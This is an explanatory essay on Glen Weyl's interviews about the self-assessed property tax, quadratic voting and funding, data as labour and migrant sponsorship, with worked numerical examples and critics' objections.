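# Glen Weyl's interviews on markets, democracy and AI, 2018 to 2026

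## Glen Weyl and the proposals he discusses in interviews

Glen Weyl (born 1985) is an American economist at Microsoft Research who designs alternatives to private property, majority voting and the unpaid collection of personal data. He grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and campaigned door to door for Bill Clinton at seven. According to Pacific Standard's 2014 profile *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30*, a British cousin had converted him to socialism by sixth grade. When his marks slipped, his father gave him Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. His marks recovered, though Weyl says the book also turned him into "a total jerk for about three years". At 13 he wrote a fan letter to the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who replied. He graduated from Princeton as valedictorian in 2007 and earned his doctorate in economics there a year later. He then spent three years at Harvard's Society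 of Fellows and three as an assistant professor at the University of Chicago before moving to Microsoft in 2014. By then he disagreed with Friedman on most social policy. In Conversations with Tyler's *Glen Weyl on Fighting COVID-19 and the Role of the Academic Expert* (2020), he said that what Friedman got most wrong was "monopoly power". Friedman saw monopolies as temporary accidents, whereas Weyl thinks they grow out of increasing returns, the extra that people produce by working together on a large scale, and that civilisation could not exist without increasing returns.

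Weyl has co-written two books. He wrote *Radical Markets* (2018) with Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, and *Plurality* (2024), about technology that helps people who differ to cooperate, mainly with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Two other collaborators come up often: Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In BreakerMag's *Vitalik Buterin Hopes This Man’s Ideas Can Break America’s Political Logjam* (2019), Weyl recalled giving seven talks a week in the months around the publication of *Radical Markets* and deciding that the people he met needed a way to find each other. He and Buterin chose the name RadicalxChange over Twitter. RadicalxChange began as a conference, had about 70 clubs around the world by January 2019, and is now a foundation. According to Microsoft's *E. Glen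 Weyl*, he leads a research group at the company called the Plural Technology Collaboratory and chairs the Plurality Institute, which he co-founded.

*Radical Markets* proposes five reforms, one in each main chapter. The first would tax property at prices that owners set themselves, and the second would let voters show how strongly they feel. The third would allow ordinary citizens to sponsor migrant workers, the fourth would stop large investment funds from holding big stakes in several competitors, and the fifth would pay people for their data. Since the EconTalk episode of 2018, interviewers have mostly asked about property, voting and data, and about a funding scheme that Weyl worked out with Buterin later that year. The recent interviews also use two terms from the debate about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.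 Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human, though Weyl also applies the word to corporations, religions and democracies.

### The self-assessed tax

An owner who can refuse to sell will hold out for more than the least she would accept, so some buyers who value the thing more than she does will walk away. Posner and Weyl (2017) took the title of *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* from the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. To show that the problem is general, they cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved in 1983 that no way of bargaining will reliably get a good to whoever values it most if the owner can always refuse and the parties cannot be sure the buyer values it more.

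Common ownership solves this problem but gives people less reason to improve the property they use. If the government owned every apartment and auctioned one-year leases, each apartment would go to the tenant who wanted it most. But tenants would have little reason to paint the walls, because fresh paint would raise the bids they had to beat the next year.

The self-assessed tax is a compromise in which owners enter a price for each of their possessions in a public register, pay a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner gave the example of an owner who lists her house at one cent to escape the tax, and said somebody will soon buy it at that price. The economist Arnold Harberger had proposed such a tax in 1965 to raise revenue in developing countries, so the 2017 paper calls it the Harberger tax. *Radical Markets*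 calls it the common ownership self-assessed tax, or COST.

Whether owners would name honest prices depends on the rate. Take an owner to whom her house is worth $400,000. If she lists it at that price there is a 10% chance each year that someone buys it, and the chance falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. She picks the price p that makes this figure as large as possible:

(p − 400,000) × chance of sale − tax rate × p

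The first part is her expected profit from a sale and the second is her tax bill.

| Price she names | Chance of sale | Result with no tax | Result at 5% tax | Result at 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 10% | $0 | −$20,000 | −$40,000 |
| $425,000 | 7.5% | $1,875 | −$19,375 | −$40,625 |
| $450,000 | 5% | $2,500 | −$20,000 | −$42,500 |
| $475,000 | 2.5% | $1,875 | −$21,875 | −$45,625 |

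With no tax, her best price is $450,000, which is $50,000 more than the house is worth to her. A 5% tax lowers her best price to $425,000, and a 10% tax lowers it to $400,000, which is what the house is worth to her.

Suppose the owner adds one dollar to the honest price of $400,000. There is a 10% chance that a buyer comes and pays the extra dollar, so her expected gain is ten cents, but a 10% tax on that dollar is also ten cents. The higher price also puts off a few buyers, but losing them costs her almost nothing, because a sale at $400,000 would have brought no profit. She doesn't gain by going below $400,000 either, because each dollar off the price saves ten cents in tax and adds at least ten cents to her expected loss from a forced sale. The honest price is therefore best for an owner when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at her true value, which is 10% here. Posner and Weyl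 make the same argument using 30% for both the tax rate and the chance of a sale.

They do not recommend going that far, because a tax on value is also a tax on improvements. In their example, an asset that lasts one year is worth $100,000, and its owner could double its value by spending $75,000. At a 30% rate, the improvement adds $30,000 to her tax. She would keep only $70,000 of the added value, less than the improvement costs, so she doesn't make it. At 10%, she would keep $90,000, so she goes ahead.

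A lower tax rate brings back some overpricing, but less harm than one might expect. In the house example, the owner's untaxed price is $450,000, and each year there is a 5% chance that this price shuts out a buyer who values the house more than she does. Such a buyer values it $25,000 more on average, so the expected loss is $1,250 a year. At half the full tax rate, she lowers the price to $425,000. The chance falls to 2.5% and the average gain forgone to $12,500, which reduces the expected loss by three quarters, to about $312 a year. Posner and Weyl want a rate well below the rate of turnover because the first cuts in the price allow the sales with the most to gain.

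Sources differ on how far below. The abstract of their paper suggests 5 to 10% a year for most assets. The body of the paper cites calculations by Weyl and Anthony Zhang that put the figure near 2.5% for factories, houses and natural resources, and a review from the Cato Institute gives the rate in *Radical Markets* as 7%. On a $400,000 house, the tax would be $10,000 a year at 2.5% and $40,000 at 10%. Posner and Weyl expected a broad version to raise 10 to 20% of national income in most developed countries. The money could replace existing taxes on capital, pay for public goods, or go back to everyone as a basic income. They acknowledged that the proposal would "seem like science fiction" to some readers, and thought it would be easiest to start with broadcast spectrum, internet domain names and leases on public resources.

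### Quadratic voting

Majority rule counts how many people are on each side but not how much they care. Weyl first published his alternative in 2012 as "quadratic vote buying", in which voters paid real money. In the version he now usually describes, each voter gets an equal budget of credits to spread over many questions, and casting n votes on one question costs n squared credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. In April 2019 the Democratic caucus of the Colorado House of Representatives used this method to rank 107 bills, giving each member 100 tokens.

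Because the total cost is the square of the number of votes, each additional vote costs 2 credits more than the one before. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. If each vote on a question is worth 6 credits to her, she stops at three, because the fourth would cost 7. A voter who cares three times as much, and values each vote at 18 credits, buys three times as many, stopping at nine because the tenth would cost 19.

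Under other pricing rules, people would not buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If every vote cost one credit, people would spend their whole budget on the question they cared about most, and those who cared most would outvote everyone else. If the cost rose with the cube of the votes, a person who cared four times as much would buy only about twice as many, and the result would move back towards one person, one vote. In *Quadratic voting*, Lalley and Weyl state the general result that only a quadratic cost makes the price of the next vote rise linearly with the number already bought. They conclude that the side with more at stake in total wins, provided that people value a vote in proportion to what a changed outcome is worth to them. A voter who saves her credits because she is sure her side will win anyway does not meet that condition.

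In a group of a hundred voters, fifty-one mildly favour a measure and spend 1 credit each, which gives them 51 votes. Forty-nine strongly oppose it and spend 9 credits each, which gives them three votes apiece, or 147 in all. The measure fails, though it would have passed by 51 to 49 under majority rule. At a flat rate of one credit per vote, the opponents would have had 441 votes. The square root lets a determined minority win without making it all-powerful. In Pacific Standard, Weyl used the example of Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure by which California's voters banned same-sex marriage. He argued that gay and lesbian Californians, who had far more at stake than anyone else, could have defeated it under quadratic voting.

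### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting needs somebody to draw up the ballot. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) instead wanted a rule that would let anyone propose a project at any time. The projects they had in mind were public goods, such as open-source software or local news, which benefit many people whether or not they contribute. The scheme was first called liberal radicalism, after another version of the paper, *Liberal Radicalism* (2018).

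A project's funding equals the sum of the square roots of its gifts, squared. Ten gifts of $1 yield (1 + 1 + … + 1)² = 10², or $100, while one gift of $10 yields (√10)², or $10. Donors gave $10 in both cases, so the other $90 for the ten small gifts comes from a matching fund, which taxpayers or a philanthropist must fill.

Squaring the sum of the gifts' square roots gives the total of the gifts plus, for each pair of donors, twice the product of their two roots. The fund pays that additional amount as the match. A project with two donors who give $1 each gets $2 in matching money, and one with ten such donors, who make 45 pairs, gets $90. A project with a single donor gets no match, so a rich person cannot use the fund to subsidise a project that only he supports.

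Buterin and colleagues chose this formula because it cancels the incentive to free-ride. Suppose each of the ten donors gets ten cents of benefit from every dollar the project spends. Together they get a dollar's worth, so the spending just pays for itself, but no one would give a dollar to get ten cents back. Without the formula, they would stop giving when another dollar would still bring the group $10 of benefit. Under the formula, adding a few cents to one person's $1 gift raises the project's total by about ten times as much, so her ten cents of benefit per dollar covers what she added. Each donor keeps giving until her own benefit falls to ten cents per dollar spent, at which point the group's benefit equals the dollar spent. The paper proves the same result for gifts of any size by showing that each donor's share of the benefit matches her share of the sum of the square roots, and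 that these shares add up to one.

Under the formula, if all ten donors double their gifts, the project's money doubles to $200. If they disagree and split into two groups of five, each group gets $25, so the total falls from $100 to $50. The match is designed this way to reward people for finding a project they can support together.

The proposal relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the organisers can tell donors apart. Otherwise, one person posing as ten could turn $10 into $100. The second is that donors don't worry about the taxes that fill the matching fund. If they do, the paper finds that funding can stop too early, in one case when another dollar would still bring $2 of benefit. For the ten donors, that is still much better than stopping when another dollar would bring $10 of benefit.

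### Data as labour

The fifth chapter of *Radical Markets* proposes paying people wages for the data that train AI systems. People produce these data without noticing that they are working. Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, gave the examples of tagging a friend in a photograph, asking Alexa to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop. Technology companies collect millions of such acts, and their algorithms learn from them. Users already get free services in return, and under the proposal they would get money as well. Lanier had suggested something similar in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, put the case to economists in a five-page paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018).

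Calling data labour instead of capital changes who has a claim to the income. If data are capital, the company that gathered them owns the returns, and people who lose jobs to automation have no share in what replaced them. Treating data as labour lets the people who produce them ask for pay and gives them a reason to do the work well. On this account, AI depends on the people who use it, and paying contributors better would make it more productive.

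The price is zero today partly because there are so few buyers. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. In a made-up example, an hour of careful photo labelling is worth $10 to a platform, and people offer ten more hours for every extra dollar of hourly pay. If several platforms competed, they would bid the wage up to $10 and get 100 hours. A single platform does best by paying $5. It gets only 50 hours but makes $5 on each, or $250 in all, whereas it would make $240 by paying either $6 or $4. Workers lose half their hourly wage, and the platform gets half as much good data as it could have used profitably. Lanier and Weyl made the point about lost data to the industry, arguing that paying people could help it grow.

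Because one user cannot bargain with a company the size of Facebook, Lanier and Weyl proposed "data labor unions", which would negotiate payment for their members, call a strike if talks failed, and vouch for the quality of the data. They also wanted laws to give users ownership of their data, and asked what a minimum data wage would mean for work that people enjoy. The paper does not set rates of pay, so it has no equivalent of the 7% tax or the squared price of a vote.

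Later in 2018 the idea was renamed "data dignity". PaymentsJournal's *Our Industry Should Consider Becoming Advocates for Data Dignity* traces the term to *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, which Lanier and Weyl published in Harvard Business Review on 26 September. The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity* quotes them describing their aim as "a true market economy coupled with a diverse, open society online". The union became a "mediator of individual data", or MID. Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* describes it as a body, larger than a person and smaller than a nation, that would handle requests and payments for its members' data. Members could still choose a free service over a fee, as long as they could see what the company had collected and how it used it.

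Weyl changed the proposal as well as its name. In January 2019 he told BreakerMag that the plan in the book "needs to be more than that", and that the problem "is not really about people getting paid". He said payment is only the part of power that economists can measure. He no longer wanted to return that power to individuals, who can do little with it alone. He wanted many overlapping organisations to hold it, including new kinds of unions and universities for the digital age.

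## EconTalk and the other interviews of 2018

*Radical Markets* came out on 8 May 2018. About two weeks later, the economist Russ Roberts released *Glen Weyl on Radical Markets* (2018), an hour-long interview on the podcast EconTalk. Weyl proposed a federal version of the self-assessed tax for real estate. He argued that the tax would end the market power homeowners have when they resell, and that the government could use the revenue to reduce inequality. In the last part of the interview, he proposed letting residents sponsor immigrants for a fee.

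At least two uneasy listeners commented on Econlib, the website that publishes EconTalk. Steve Schow wrote that Weyl "kind of hand waved away the specifics", which he thought were huge in this case. The other felt that Weyl and Posner had extended eminent domain, the government's power to force a sale for public use, to all property. Other interviewers also pressed Weyl on the specifics that year.

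### A price on every home

Weyl's case against private property came largely from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax away the whole value of land. Weyl retold one of George's stories to ProMarket, the University of Chicago's blog on competition. In the story, a settler takes a thousand acres or more of empty savannah. Others settle around him, a city grows up, and he becomes the richest man in St. Louis because he owns half the centre. He did nothing to earn this wealth except keep the land, and he may have no idea how to develop a city.

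In the Mack Institute's *Markets can Be an Egalitarian Force that Liberates People*, an interview at the Wharton business school, Weyl described how owners who refuse to sell can harm everyone else. A developer who needs a whole block has to bargain with each owner, and any of them can hold out. Weyl said that in many cases the plots would be worth three times as much together as separately. If every plot had a standing price, the developer could pay it without bargaining.

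The philosophers Ken Taylor and Debra Satz put the obvious objection to Weyl on Philosophy Talk, a radio programme, in July 2018. Satz imagined an owner with children at the local school and neighbours she cares about, who doesn't want to sell but can't afford the tax on a price high enough to deter every buyer. Weyl answered that she could afford it, because most families would receive about $24,000 a year from the tax on everybody's property and pay about $1,500 on their own. Even a family that raised its price tenfold, he said, would come out about $10,000 ahead.

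Those figures don't fit the 7% tax he was proposing. In The Politic's *A Yale Researcher Explains*, Weyl put an ordinary American's net wealth at $60,000 to $70,000, and 7% of $65,000 is about $4,550. Ten times that is about $45,500, nearly twice the dividend.

A family could still afford a smaller increase. Suppose its $65,000 is all equity in a $250,000 house and the rest is mortgaged. Weyl told the Mack Institute that the tax would fall only on equity, so the family would have $19,450 of its dividend left after tax. Each $100,000 it added to the price would add $7,000 a year to the tax, so it could list the house at about $528,000 before the tax used up its dividend. Hardly anyone except a developer who wanted the whole block would pay double for an ordinary house. If combining plots really triples their value, that developer could pay $528,000 and still make money, so the families with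 most to fear are those whose land Weyl most wanted to free up.

People who own their homes outright would do much worse. The economist David Henderson, who reviewed the book and posted extracts on Econlib, had lived in the same house for 32 years and raised his children there. He thought it would sell for about $900,000, so the tax would be $63,000 a year. To be safe, he would probably name $1 million and pay $70,000.

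Henderson was using current prices, but Weyl expected the tax to lower them sharply. Suppose buyers want a return of 3.5% a year. They will pay $900,000 for a house that saves them $31,500 a year in rent. With a 7% tax, they need 10.5%, so they will pay only $300,000. The tax then takes $21,000 of the $31,500, or two thirds, the share of property value that Weyl usually gave. Henderson's yearly bill would be about a third of what he feared, but his house would lose $600,000 in resale value. If the tax were introduced all at once, many people with large mortgages would owe more than their homes were worth.

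ProMarket asked whether having everything always for sale would make life a "dog eat dog" jungle. At a Google talk subtitled by VoiceTube, an audience member told Weyl that removing an owner who had been outbid and wouldn't leave "requires violence". Weyl gave much the same answer each time. He said that stability already costs money and that the rich have most of it. Poorer people either rent, and the landlord can raise the rent, or have mortgages, and the bank can take the house. Under his system, everyone would get a dividend and could spend it on as much stability as they liked by naming a higher price.

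This is a good answer for renters, who would gain the dividend and have no house to lose, but a much weaker one for owners. An owner can refuse any offer today, but under the tax she could only make a sale less likely. Weyl accepted that, because he thought the wealthy got their security by "hoarding resources away from the rest of us". Taylor, who had bought a Bay Area house now worth what he called an obscene amount, asked whether Weyl was calling him a hoarder.

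Some of Econlib's readers raised the cost of moving. Maynard Brandon listed the agent's commission, the removal costs, the disruption and the expense of finding another house. Weyl's usual advice, to name a higher price, would cover these costs if a buyer came. But another reader, Richard Fulmer, pointed out that the owner would then pay tax on them. If moving would cost her $40,000 and she adds that to her price, she pays an extra $2,800 a year at a 7% tax rate, even if nobody ever buys the house. Fulmer thought his best option would be to let his house look run down, which would put off buyers and let him name a low price.

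Julien Couvreur doubted that the tax would even stop people holding out. An owner with five plots in the path of a highway could sell one at the listed price, then raise the price of the other four. She would pay more tax while she waited, but the builder would need the remaining plots even more than before. A rule against changing prices for a while might solve this, but it would also stop honest owners from correcting a mistake.

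When Taylor kept returning to Bay Area housing, Weyl said, "I don't want to start with housing." He was talking to American regulators about broadcast spectrum, and to the British government about oil drilling rights and landing slots at Heathrow. He gave Quartz a fuller order, starting with spectrum and drilling rights, then intellectual property, businesses, stocks and bonds, then commercial buildings and second homes, and finally people's main homes. By then people would already be receiving the dividend from the tax on everything else, which makes his answer about stability more plausible. The EconTalk conversation, like most of the others, focused on the use of the tax that he thought was furthest off.

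### Selfishness and strong feelings

Satz also worried that markets produce their results without anybody having to care about anyone else. Weyl thought his system would make people less selfish. He argued that an owner today has no reason to care what happens to her neighbour's property, but if she could buy any of it and received a share of the income from all of it, she would start to distinguish less between her things and other people's. Satz called this a conjecture. Weyl replied that the design didn't depend on it, and quoted Rousseau's aim of taking people as they are and laws as they might be.

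She raised the same problem with quadratic voting, since racists may care a great deal, and Taylor added that single-issue voters could put everything into one cause. Weyl said that people who did so would get fewer votes overall, and that in a survey of 6,000 people only one had spent every credit on a single question. He also said that many progressive men claimed to strongly support equal pay for women but backed off once they had a limited budget of credits, while women did not. The survey is weak evidence because nothing was at stake, and people might well concentrate their credits if the result would become law.

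Satz pointed out that the system measures how strongly people feel, not how much they know, citing climate deniers as an example. Weyl believed that knowledge and passion usually go together but didn't want to rest the argument on that. He said that in a democracy, experts like the three of them shouldn't decide who counts as knowledgeable.

### Sponsoring a migrant

Posner and Weyl had already caused a row over immigration in February 2018 with a Politico article, "Sponsor An Immigrant Yourself". They proposed letting any citizen sponsor one migrant at a time, in return for a share of what the migrant gained by moving. Their imaginary sponsor, Mary Turner of Wheeling, West Virginia, had just lost her job. Weyl told Quartz that working-class voters have little reason to support migration today because migrants and their employers get most of the benefit, and that sponsorship would pay these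 voters to support it. The migrant wouldn't have to work for the sponsor, but would live nearby and see them regularly, which Weyl hoped would reduce xenophobia.

Critics compared the plan to the colonial practice of bringing people to America in return for years of bound labour. Above the Law titled its article *Law Professor Proposes Bringing Back Indentured Servitude* (2018). The law professor Brishen Rogers argued that the plan repeated many of the worst features of existing guest-worker schemes and could leave migrants in debt servitude. Rogers noted that Weyl regretted the tone and title of the article proposing the plan but stood by its argument. Weyl was still wary of the subject when he spoke at Google. Hal Varian, the company's chief economist, said that colonial apprenticeships, in which people worked for seven years for whoever had brought them over, were a successful way of teaching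 a trade, and Weyl replied, "I wouldn't say that too loudly."

Weyl told ProMarket that the charge was a mistake, because nobody would be indentured: "You have an absolute right to leave." He told Quartz that a migrant could always make a new contract with another sponsor. But the contract might also include a fixed payment, and someone who couldn't make it might "have to leave or something like that". So migrants would be free to leave a sponsor, but their right to stay in the country seems to depend on having one and keeping up the payments. A migrant in that position would think hard before complaining about a sponsor, which is close to what Rogers feared.

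ProMarket's interviewer pictured an underclass living in people's basements on less than the minimum wage. Weyl agreed there would be some abuse and said the design would have to prevent it. He thought it condescending to deny hundreds of millions of people a better life for that reason, and compared it to keeping women out of work because some men harass them. Quartz asked why a migrant with a job, who already pays taxes, should also have to pay a local sponsor. Weyl said he wanted the wealthy people who profit from migration to share their gains, but under his plan the sponsor's money would come out of the migrant's gains.

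Weyl was more convincing about what happens without such a scheme. Rich countries turn away most would-be migrants, and he called the result "a global apartheid system". Someone who would otherwise stay in Haiti might reasonably accept terms that look harsh in France. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, called sponsorship the best idea in a book he mostly disagreed with.

### What Weyl said about AI

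EconTalk's description of the episode doesn't mention AI or data, but Weyl talked about both elsewhere that spring. In Marketplace's *Should we be getting paid for providing data?* (2018), he said that everybody was worried about AI taking their jobs, while people inside companies like Microsoft knew that the systems only worked because of data from ordinary people. He told the audience at Google that AI was more like "broadcasting of our data" than a feat of brilliant engineers. Posner and Weyl had another name for AI, "collective intelligence", according to The Economist's *What if people were paid for their data?*.

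Weyl proposed paying people for the work of producing data. In *Should Social Media Companies Pay Us For Our Data?*, Vanek Smith (2018) told NPR listeners that Facebook was worth about twice as much as Walmart but had only about 25,000 employees, while Walmart had more than a million in the United States alone. Weyl attributed the difference to Facebook's users working for nothing. He wanted companies to compete for their data and estimated that most people should get roughly $1,000 a year. He also wanted users to be treated with more respect. He told Marketplace that young men who play video games all day, and perhaps bully people online because they feel left out, could find "dignity" in being paid for their skill. The word "dignity" became part of the proposal's name later that year.

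Varian's figures were much lower. Facebook made a profit of about $10 billion a year and had 2 billion users, or $5 per user. He said Google already paid thousands of people around the world to label data and rate web pages, and used the data it got for free to improve products that everybody enjoyed. Weyl said he had done different calculations but agreed that the sums were small "at the moment". That is hard to reconcile with his estimate of $1,000, because paying that much to 200 million Americans would cost $200 billion a year, twenty times Facebook's profit.

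Weyl's better argument was that if AI became as important as investors in Google and Microsoft expected, and nobody paid for the data behind it, there would be "fake unemployment". People would be counted as unemployed while still producing something valuable. The argument holds only if AI keeps depending on what ordinary people supply and there is some way to measure what each person's data is worth. The Economist reported that research on measuring that value was in its infancy.

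Weyl told ProMarket that blaming technology alone for making people poorer was "largely an excuse" for failing to reform institutions. Varian disagreed. Labour's share of income had fallen in nearly every industry and country since about 1980, and he thought it more natural to attribute this to computers, which cut costs everywhere, than to suppose that competition had weakened everywhere at once. Weyl replied that refrigeration and air conditioning had also cut costs, but governments had kept up then through unions, antitrust policy and the welfare state. Weyl's explanation still requires many governments to have stopped keeping up at about the same time, a coincidence similar to the one Varian found hard to believe.

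Weyl told ProMarket that data unions could strike by using software to cut all their members off from a service at once, and that anyone who got round the block would be "scabbing" in front of their friends. But at an event in Chicago the same week, he had said that Facebook should "probably be nationalized", along with Uber. When ProMarket asked about this, he said Facebook had hardly innovated since it became dominant and controlled a new kind of public square, whose rules the public ought to decide. He admitted that this was partly at odds with the book.

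## Interviews from 2019 to 2023: technocracy, and AI as an ideology

In *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms that make capitalism & democracy work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview of more than two and a half hours, Weyl criticised his own book. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was research director of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Weyl said *Radical Markets* was "too individualistic", above all in the chapters on migration and data, because it treated people as isolated and contained little about the groups they belong to. He still thought each proposal would improve on the status quo. But he no longer liked the word "policy", which sounded elitist and technocratic to him, and he spent much of the interview attacking the idea that clever people should design society for everyone else.

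### A scheme that might work too well

Weyl was most enthusiastic about quadratic funding, which tops up small gifts so that nobody gains by leaving the giving to others. He raised its main danger himself, which is that the formula assumes people are selfish. Ten selfish donors will stop giving at the right point, when another dollar of spending would bring each of them ten cents of benefit, or a dollar in total. But if each donor also values every other donor's benefit a third as much as her own, that dollar is worth 40 cents to her, and the group keeps giving until another dollar brings only 25 cents of benefit in total.

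Wiblin saw how people with strong views could exploit this. Someone who cares about foreigners as much as about his neighbours would give a lot to global projects and draw a large match from a fund designed for less altruistic people. Weyl proposed paying out only a fraction of the formula's amount. In the example, paying a quarter would bring the altruistic donors' giving back to the right level, but ten selfish donors would then stop giving when another dollar would still bring $4 of benefit. Weyl admitted that no fraction would suit everybody if some people are more altruistic than others.

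Even a tenth of the formula's amount, he said, would be a dramatic improvement on unaided giving. That is true for a million selfish people, who would stop giving when another dollar would still bring $10 of benefit. Unaided, they would stop when it would still bring $1 million. But for a group of ten, a tenth of the formula's amount is no more than the donors put in.

When Wiblin asked whether the scheme would beat existing ways of paying for public goods, Weyl compared it to fusion power, which could supply a huge amount of energy but "can also explode", so the challenge is containing it. Wiblin then raised collusion, in which one person pays others to give on his behalf, and thought organisers could police it. Weyl agreed that collusion, along with people posing as several donors, was the central weakness. Paying out a smaller fraction of the formula's amount does much less to contain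 these problems. If the fund pays a quarter, ten conspirators who put in $1 each still collect $25, and any ring of more than four makes a profit.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Weyl was most critical of the rationalist community, a loose and largely online group that tries to reason more clearly and with less bias. He said they talk mainly to people who share their methods, though most useful knowledge comes from elsewhere. He argued that people who believe only they can see the truth grow frustrated with everyone else and may end up wanting to rule. He said many had joined the community with moderate views and drifted towards neoreaction, a movement that wants a small propertied elite to govern.

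Wiblin described himself as part of an unusually well-informed elite, yet said that nothing appalled him more than neoreactionary politics. He asked Weyl what explained his case. Weyl answered that he was describing a tendency with exceptions. Neither man had figures. One exception barely weakens a claim about a tendency, but Weyl named nobody who had moved towards neoreactionary politics, and his explanation would apply to any group that keeps to itself. Many religious and academic communities do so without turning against democracy.

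Wiblin raised a milder version of the elitist argument, that surveys find many voters misinformed. Weyl asked what Wiblin knew about the candidates for local office where he lived. Wiblin, who couldn't vote there, knew nothing about them, and Weyl said he knew nothing about his own local candidates either. Weyl thought people know about different things, and that quadratic voting would let them spend their votes on what they understand. He cited the political scientist Martin Gilens, who finds that on almost every issue some members of each social class are well informed. Most wealthy people are, but the well-informed poorer voters are outnumbered by the rest of their class. Wiblin wondered whether people who learn more might become less certain, and so vote less strongly. Weyl replied, "That's not the evidence we have," but didn't name a study.

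His case against effective altruism, the movement to which 80,000 Hours belongs, was similar. He described it, in what he admitted was a caricature, as people who think themselves unusually rational acquiring a lot of money and using it to fix the world without consulting those affected. He particularly disliked "earning to give", taking a high-paying job in order to donate. He had known many people who followed that advice and "ended up in a bad place", though he wasn't sure how many had just used it as an excuse. Wiblin agreed that 80,000 Hours had been too keen on the idea at first. But he had seen few people lose their ideals in such jobs, and acknowledged that he might be hearing only from those who had kept them.

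Wiblin argued more convincingly about the history of effective altruism. Weyl said effective altruists had come to worry about catastrophes and the legitimacy of institutions only after years of reasoning among themselves, and would have got there sooner by listening to others. Wiblin, who had watched the movement develop, remembered that its early members already worried about long-term disasters, and that talking to outsiders had pushed them towards more conventional goals such as economic growth. If he is right, talking to outsiders moved them away from the conclusions Weyl preferred.

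### Planning, Facebook and "collective human intelligence"

Both men admired *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political scientist James C. Scott describes how planners do harm by imposing neat schemes on places they don't understand. Scott calls this outlook high modernism. Weyl cited Jane Jacobs, who saw that cafés and other street life kept New York safe because people were watching. The planners wanted grids and separate zones.

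Wiblin thought high modernism was underrated. He argued that modern farming produces far more food at much lower prices, vaccination programmes have eradicated diseases, and the census is useful. He said that Scott dwells on the failures, some of which later turned out well. Weyl didn't dispute the examples, but replied that each activity needs "an appropriate level of organization", since too little loses the benefits of science and too much ignores what people on the ground know.

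He then turned to Facebook, which picks a measure to maximise, such as how long people stay on the site, and sets a learning algorithm to raise it. Most of the company's staff live in the United States, so they may notice if their own children become addicted. But Weyl said it had nobody in Myanmar, where posts on the site had helped stir up violence against the Rohingya minority. The numbers could look good while people were "getting hacked to pieces". He blamed the company's belief that algorithms could do the work, and said it spent only about 10% of the value it added on labour.

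Wiblin agreed about Facebook, but the two sets of examples are compatible. A vaccine works in much the same way in most countries, and doctors can see when it fails. A post's effect on what people do depends on local language and politics, and measuring time spent on the site does not capture it. Weyl had something like this distinction in mind when he said that effective altruists did better on global catastrophes, where there is little local knowledge to miss.

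After the Facebook example, Weyl made his main remark about AI, that companies were losing human input because of abstract ideas about artificial intelligence, "which is really just collective human intelligence". Some of that intelligence comes from programmers and some from the data that everyone else supplies, but he wanted people in between to take part too. Posner and Weyl had already called AI "collective intelligence" in 2018, when they used the idea to argue for paying people. Weyl now also used it to argue that people should help run the systems, because without them the systems make mistakes that nobody notices.

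Near the end of the 2019 interview, Wiblin asked what might persuade Weyl that a technocratic elite should govern. Weyl imagined a few people with the powers of the AI characters in the film *Her*, who outgrow their human companions. He said there would then be "real questions" about whether ordinary people still had something to contribute, though he guessed that such beings would go their own way. Wiblin called this science fiction. Weyl's defence of democracy therefore rested partly on a factual belief that no mind is so far ahead of the rest that it has nothing to learn from them.

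### Whether Weyl is a technocrat too

Wiblin reported that the economist Arnold Kling saw Weyl's proposals as the work of another social designer trying to remake politics and markets. Weyl replied that private property is designed too. If people leave it alone, he said, a Rockefeller or a Facebook ends up designing everything to suit itself, so keeping power dispersed takes deliberate work. He accused Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts Conversations with Tyler, of wanting Americans to adapt to every new technology while treating the voting system as too delicate to change.

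This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the present system grew by itself. Wiblin's next objection was harder to answer. He said officials would have to run the self-assessed tax, which would give them a frightening new power over people's homes and businesses. Weyl replied that none of his ideas created new centres of power and that they could more or less run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, although he had earlier called blockchain "a dead end". He then switched to quadratic voting because listeners hadn't heard the tax explained. So he never said who would set the tax rate, for which his published figures ranged from about 2.5% to 10%.

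Quadratic voting also needs such decisions. Wiblin had asked what would stop a hostile group from repeatedly putting a ban on gay marriage to the vote until gay voters ran out of credits. Weyl suggested charging credits to put a question on the ballot, so that the attackers would run out first, but someone would have to decide how many to charge.

Six months later, in the essay *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as leaving most of governance to experts. He said that he had grown up in a highly technocratic culture and that most RadicalxChange members had once believed in technocracy. He thought outsiders were perhaps more likely to confuse the movement with technocracy than with any other ideology. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that "technocrat", like "statist", is a name people only give to others. Alexander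 said he wasn't defending technocracy but did like evidence-based policy. Weyl had similarly told Wiblin that he liked randomised trials and often took part in them. Their disagreement is therefore about how much experts should decide without asking anyone, and defining technocracy as leaving "most" of governance to experts doesn't settle that.

During the pandemic, Weyl co-chaired a Harvard project that designed a US-wide system of mass testing, contact tracing and supported isolation. Conversations with Tyler interviewed him about it on 20 April 2020. The system would have needed people to trust it enough to take the tests, name those they had met and stay at home if infected. According to the Niskanen Center (2022), the Trump administration seriously considered the plan and then abandoned it, so nobody learned whether Americans would have complied.

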